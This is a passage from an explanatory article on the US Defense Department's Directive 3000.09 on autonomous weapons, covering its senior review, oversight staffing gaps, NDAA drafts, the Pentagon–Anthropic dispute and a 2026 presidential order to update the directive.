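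Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. That makes them closer to strong advice for most military AI, but Directive 3000.09 requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the strategy built on the tenets.

The senior officials who check this before fielding may have little information to rely on. Bot Mutiny reported that CDAO records showed 29 of the 64 lines of effort incomplete in April 2026. The department's Responsible AI council, where its components are supposed to work out shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, so most of the survey took place while the council was not meeting. Officials from four components said they had problems in that period that would have benefited from collaboration. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its 10 authorised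 posts by February 2026. Oliverio (2026) also reported this figure in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. CDAO officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the remaining posts during its restructuring.

Until August 2025, the CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The CDAO now works under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before formal development. This could make it easier for the two to write testable requirements together, but it gives the CDAO less independence from an official whose decisions depend on the CDAO's advice.

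In January 2026 a new department strategy prioritized speed. GAO described it as clarifying that Responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. That concern is rather different from bias or the ability to switch a system off, although the strategy left the directive's five principles in place. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication.

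### The Senate committee's version

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence policy bill that says more about human judgment than the directive does. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. As the Arms Control Association described the draft, weapons would have to:

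- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an engagement
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy

Much of this builds on the directive, but the records would go beyond it. The directive requires technology that relevant staff can audit and explain, but it does not specify that a weapon must log why it chose each target. Such a log could help investigators work out whether a bad strike came from the commander's order, the operator's mistake or the software. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so that the services could learn from one another's accidents.

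The requirement for manual control could be a problem for weapons meant to work through jamming, because nobody can take over a drone that has lost its link. How serious the problem is would depend on whether the law required a working link throughout the mission or only a design that permits manual control when a link exists.

The bill would put the senior review into law, so the department could no longer abolish it by rewriting the directive. It would also set criteria for testing and require the director of operational testing to ensure that weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. But the administration's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds, making both its existing duties and the new ones harder to carry out.

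The draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology, and the committee's Republican majority accepted its provisions into the base text. The provisions largely follow a bill that Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons had introduced two days earlier.

A 2026 Senate bill addresses the possibility that a future Secretary changes the AI principles. It defines them "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so a later memorandum could not weaken the legal requirement.

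The House Armed Services Committee approved its own defence policy bill on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The House bill is H.R. 8800 and the Senate's is S. 4784. The Senate committee's provisions can become law only if both chambers accept them in a final text and either the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

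## Restraint or permission: the claim that the directive is not a ban

When the new directive came out in January 2023, Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported. The text supports his statement, since it does not forbid the department to build any weapon, even one that finds and attacks people on its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for Congress, adds that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy prohibits neither the development nor the use of lethal autonomous weapons.

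But a weapon outside the exemptions cannot go ahead unless three senior officials all approve it. Some designs should always fail review, such as a weapon that can neither keep to its commander's limits nor stop when it exceeds them. A building code similarly bans no type of building, but an inspector can refuse a permit for one that would fall down. Kahn described the policy more exactly than Horowitz did, saying that it does not prohibit or allow any specific type of system but sets out when a system needs extra scrutiny.

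In Just Security, Tan says the natural reading of the directive is that the US military does not currently authorise the deployment of any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. That is right if it means that nobody is known to have approved one. But the directive contains no such rule, and the senior officials could still approve one.

Early research needs no approval. Horowitz said the policy "does not, does not, cover S&T", meaning science and technology work such as laboratory research and field experiments. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, even the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's experimental uncrewed ships, were still at that stage in early 2023. Leaving research out makes sense because officials need trial results to judge a weapon.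 But by the first review, a service may have spent years and a great deal of money on a design, which makes it harder to reject the weapon.

### Clear rules as a safeguard and as a green light

Kahn argues that the revision helps because people on both sides had misread the old policy, and a clearer text addresses both misreadings. In her account, Human Rights Watch mistook the 2012 directive for a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons because it had a limited lifespan, but all the department's directives do. Some Pentagon leaders also thought the policy more restrictive than it was and treated the review as a barrier.

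She overstates two points. She writes that the 2012 policy placed no restrictions on development or use, but it required senior approval before development and again before fielding. She also says that the misreading helped give rise to Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition seeking a ban. Human Rights Watch says it co-founded that campaign in 2012, and the directive did not appear until 21 November of that year, so a misreading of it can hardly have contributed much to the founding.

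Gregory Allen, who runs an AI centre at CSIS and used to work in the department, was more impressed by the reviewers' seniority. In the CSIS interview, he told Horowitz that "senior review" almost undersold the process, which he called "astonishingly senior". Horowitz agreed that it was "a huge bureaucratic lift".

The officials also have different jobs, so a weapon that satisfies the head of research may still worry the head of policy, and either can stop it. But they all answer to the Secretary of Defense, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review. The process therefore protects well against a careless programme office, but much less well against a Secretary determined to have a particular weapon.

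Horowitz answered that the department has its own reasons to be strict. He said that an unsafe or unpredictable weapon "doesn't work", and that commanders need to trust what they use. This argument is persuasive for malfunctions that endanger a military's own side, but less so for harm to civilians, because a weapon can be useful to an army and still kill more bystanders than an outsider would accept. An army at war may also prefer using an unreliable weapon to waiting a year for a reliable one.

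Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision would make autonomous weapons easier to develop. He told Breaking Defense that the added controls might sound daunting, but he took them as "a green light to commanders and project managers", who could now see what requirements they had to meet. Scharre agreed that the new directive set up the mechanics for carrying out reviews. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the campaign against killer robots, said the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint".

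So supporters and critics largely agree about the directive's effect but disagree about whether it is welcome. The supporters have the stronger argument here. When nobody knows how to start a review, cautious officials propose nothing and impatient ones try to avoid the review. A workable procedure at least sends weapons to reviewers who can reject them. But it restrains anyone only if those reviewers are willing to do so, and no rejection is publicly known.

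One of the new exemptions is harder to justify. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment need no senior review. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If the dog came near a formation of enemy tanks, it could fire on them, even though tanks usually have people inside.

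Kallenborn argued that almost any shot a drone fires in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. An operator would still have to supervise the robot dog and be able to stop it, but a military service could apply this exemption very broadly.

### The case for a treaty, and the Pentagon's alternative

Human Rights Watch wants some rules that no official can set aside. With Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, it proposes banning weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and banning autonomous weapons that target people. All other autonomous weapons would have to remain under meaningful human control. The directive contains neither ban, and its definition of minimising failure excludes never engaging targets, which is the result Human Rights Watch wants for autonomous weapons that target people.

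The Harvard International Human Rights Clinic concluded that the directive could facilitate the development of autonomous weapons instead of adequately controlling it. The two organisations also object that the policy:

- applies only to the Department of Defense, and so not to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border agencies
- permits sales to other countries under existing export procedures
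- lasts no more than ten years
- allows waivers and gives the public little information about reviews

The first objection is to the lack of a government-wide policy, since a Pentagon directive could not bind the CIA. The ten-year limit matters little because the department can renew a directive, as it did with this one. The objection about sales is stronger, because the United States no longer has exclusive control over a weapon once it leaves the country, and senior officials' judgment about how American crews would use it may not hold for the buyer's crews.

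The US government has opposed negotiating new international law on these weapons, partly on humanitarian grounds. In a March 2018 paper, it argued that automated target identification and engagement can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If that is true of some weapons, a ban on the whole type would lead to more deaths. But the argument depends on how the weapons perform in combat, and it does not show that banning only weapons that target people would be a mistake.

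The government promoted voluntary commitments instead of a treaty. A code of conduct it proposed in 2021 won little support. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department issued on 9 November 2023, won more. By 27 November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Horowitz told CSIS that the declaration set "strong norms of responsible behavior" and came from the same commitment as the directive.

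Human Rights Watch wrote in 2023 that more than 70 countries considered a treaty necessary, urgent and achievable. The last of these was doubtful, because the United Nations talks work by consensus and several of the countries investing most heavily in military AI have resisted a binding agreement. Other countries could negotiate one elsewhere, but it would not bind a military power that stayed out.

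The United States supports the declaration, which is an advantage, but a government can endorse it and then ignore it without breaking any law. If the Pentagon wants others to rely on good governance instead of a treaty, it helps if they can see the governance working, and the department has become less open about this.

### Has any weapon been through the review?

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo senior review. The Congressional Research Service reported the same month that no weapon was known to have gone through the review, and explained that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons.

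After the revision, officials stopped answering questions about individual weapons. On 30 January 2023 one official told campaign groups that he could not comment on specific weapons, even about the years under the old directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of similar replies. Horowitz said there were "lots of conversations" about different systems, but would not discuss any of them.

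An unnamed senior official came closest to an answer in August 2023, telling DefenseScoop, "We have started that process," but could not say much more because the matter was classified. The remark might mean that officials were reviewing a weapon, or only that the new working group had begun to advise the services.

The department disclosed how many reviews it had completed when the number was zero, but now it will not. An enemy could start preparing for a weapon named as under review, which is a good reason to withhold the name but does not explain withholding the count. The department may have stopped giving the number because reviews have begun or because it decided to say less in general, and outsiders cannot tell which. Either way, the refusal is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's announcement of the revised directive, which professed a commitment to being "a transparent global leader"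 on military autonomy and AI.

The March 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's paper no longer includes the finding that no weapon is known to have gone through the review. It says only that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons or already has them.

Congress should know more than the public, because a law for fiscal year 2025 requires the Secretary to send the defence committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found a gap in these arrangements in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence policy acts. The Pentagon must tell the committees how long it expects a waiver to last, but it does not have to tell them if it extends one, and a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the yearly report. They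 suggest requiring an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration.

The Replicator programme made the lack of information more important. Hicks launched it in 2023 to field thousands of "attritable" drones (cheap enough to lose) within two years. Horowitz explained that militaries used to choose between precise weapons and large numbers of them, and now needed "precise mass". Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, called the programme's technological and personnel challenges immense.

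Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, and under the directive's definitions she was right. A Replicator drone that was unarmed, or that could attack only targets an operator had selected, would need no senior review. Deliveries of drones would therefore not show that officials had reviewed any. But the programme creates pressure for more autonomy, because a few operators cannot easily select targets for hundreds of drones at once, especially if an enemy is jamming the radio links.

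Senior officials have said the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Russia may already have one. According to Tan, it deployed a drone called the V2U in February 2025 that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous and that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Such reports are hard to verify. Some analysts thought Turkey's Kargu-2 drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, but its manufacturer disputes this.

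### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued an AI strategy that included the line "speed wins". According to Basumallik and colleagues, the strategy also treated moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The Arms Control Association reported that the department's new policy required AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

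According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies for the Pentagon but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Arms Control Association called the action the Pentagon took against the company in February and March coercive and unprecedented.

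The department was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other frontier model, in an autonomous weapon. Basumallik and colleagues note that the directive still featured prominently in the dispute. It helps the department's case somewhat, because it shows that a lawful use would still be subject to checks. Before the military could field an autonomous weapon that ran on Claude, the weapon would have to pass tests in realistic conditions and, unless exempt, the senior review.

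The directive also supports some of what Amodei said. If he was right about reliability, a weapon that depended on a frontier model should fail those tests. The company and the department could then agree that the models were not ready but still disagree about who should decide when they would be.

For a company in Anthropic's position, the directive is a poor substitute for a contract term because it is policy, not law. The department can rewrite it, or the Deputy Secretary can waive the review, without asking the supplier. A contract term normally lasts until both sides agree to change it.

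The best argument on the government's side is that an elected government and its chain of command, not a company's executives, should decide how the military fights. This is a serious argument against letting suppliers set the limits, but it does not justify letting the Pentagon alone set them, since Congress is also elected and could put them into law.

### The June 2026 order to update the directive

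President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. It gives the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a yearly review of the directive to keep up with AI. The update must ensure that the department adopts AI systems deliberately and that these systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It must also be consistent with the memorandum's general policy on AI.

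These instructions leave most of the choices open. The memorandum does not mention the senior review, the waiver or appropriate levels of human judgment. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. The update could have that effect, but the memorandum does not require it.

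Parts of the memorandum point towards looser rules. It attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The directive's review is an obvious candidate for removal because it requires three senior approvals twice.

Other parts could make the rules stricter. AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Under the accompanying definitions, a robust system must maintain its performance even outside its intended operating conditions, whereas the reliability principle in the 2023 directive covers only defined uses. A controllable system must allow monitoring and corrective action as needed. If the department applied that requirement to every weapon at all times, a drone that attacked after losing its radio link might not qualify.

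The memorandum is much clearer about suppliers. The government must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or prevent its use. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

That summer, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as a relatively obscure document at the centre of a fierce argument about military AI. The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 directive is apparently still in force. The department might have updated it without an announcement, but a law for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain why.

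The House version of the next defence policy act would also require an update within a year of becoming law. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the bill is more specific than the president's order. The new policy would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force.

Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If the command starts work before an update to the directive takes effect, the 2023 rules will apply to its weapons.
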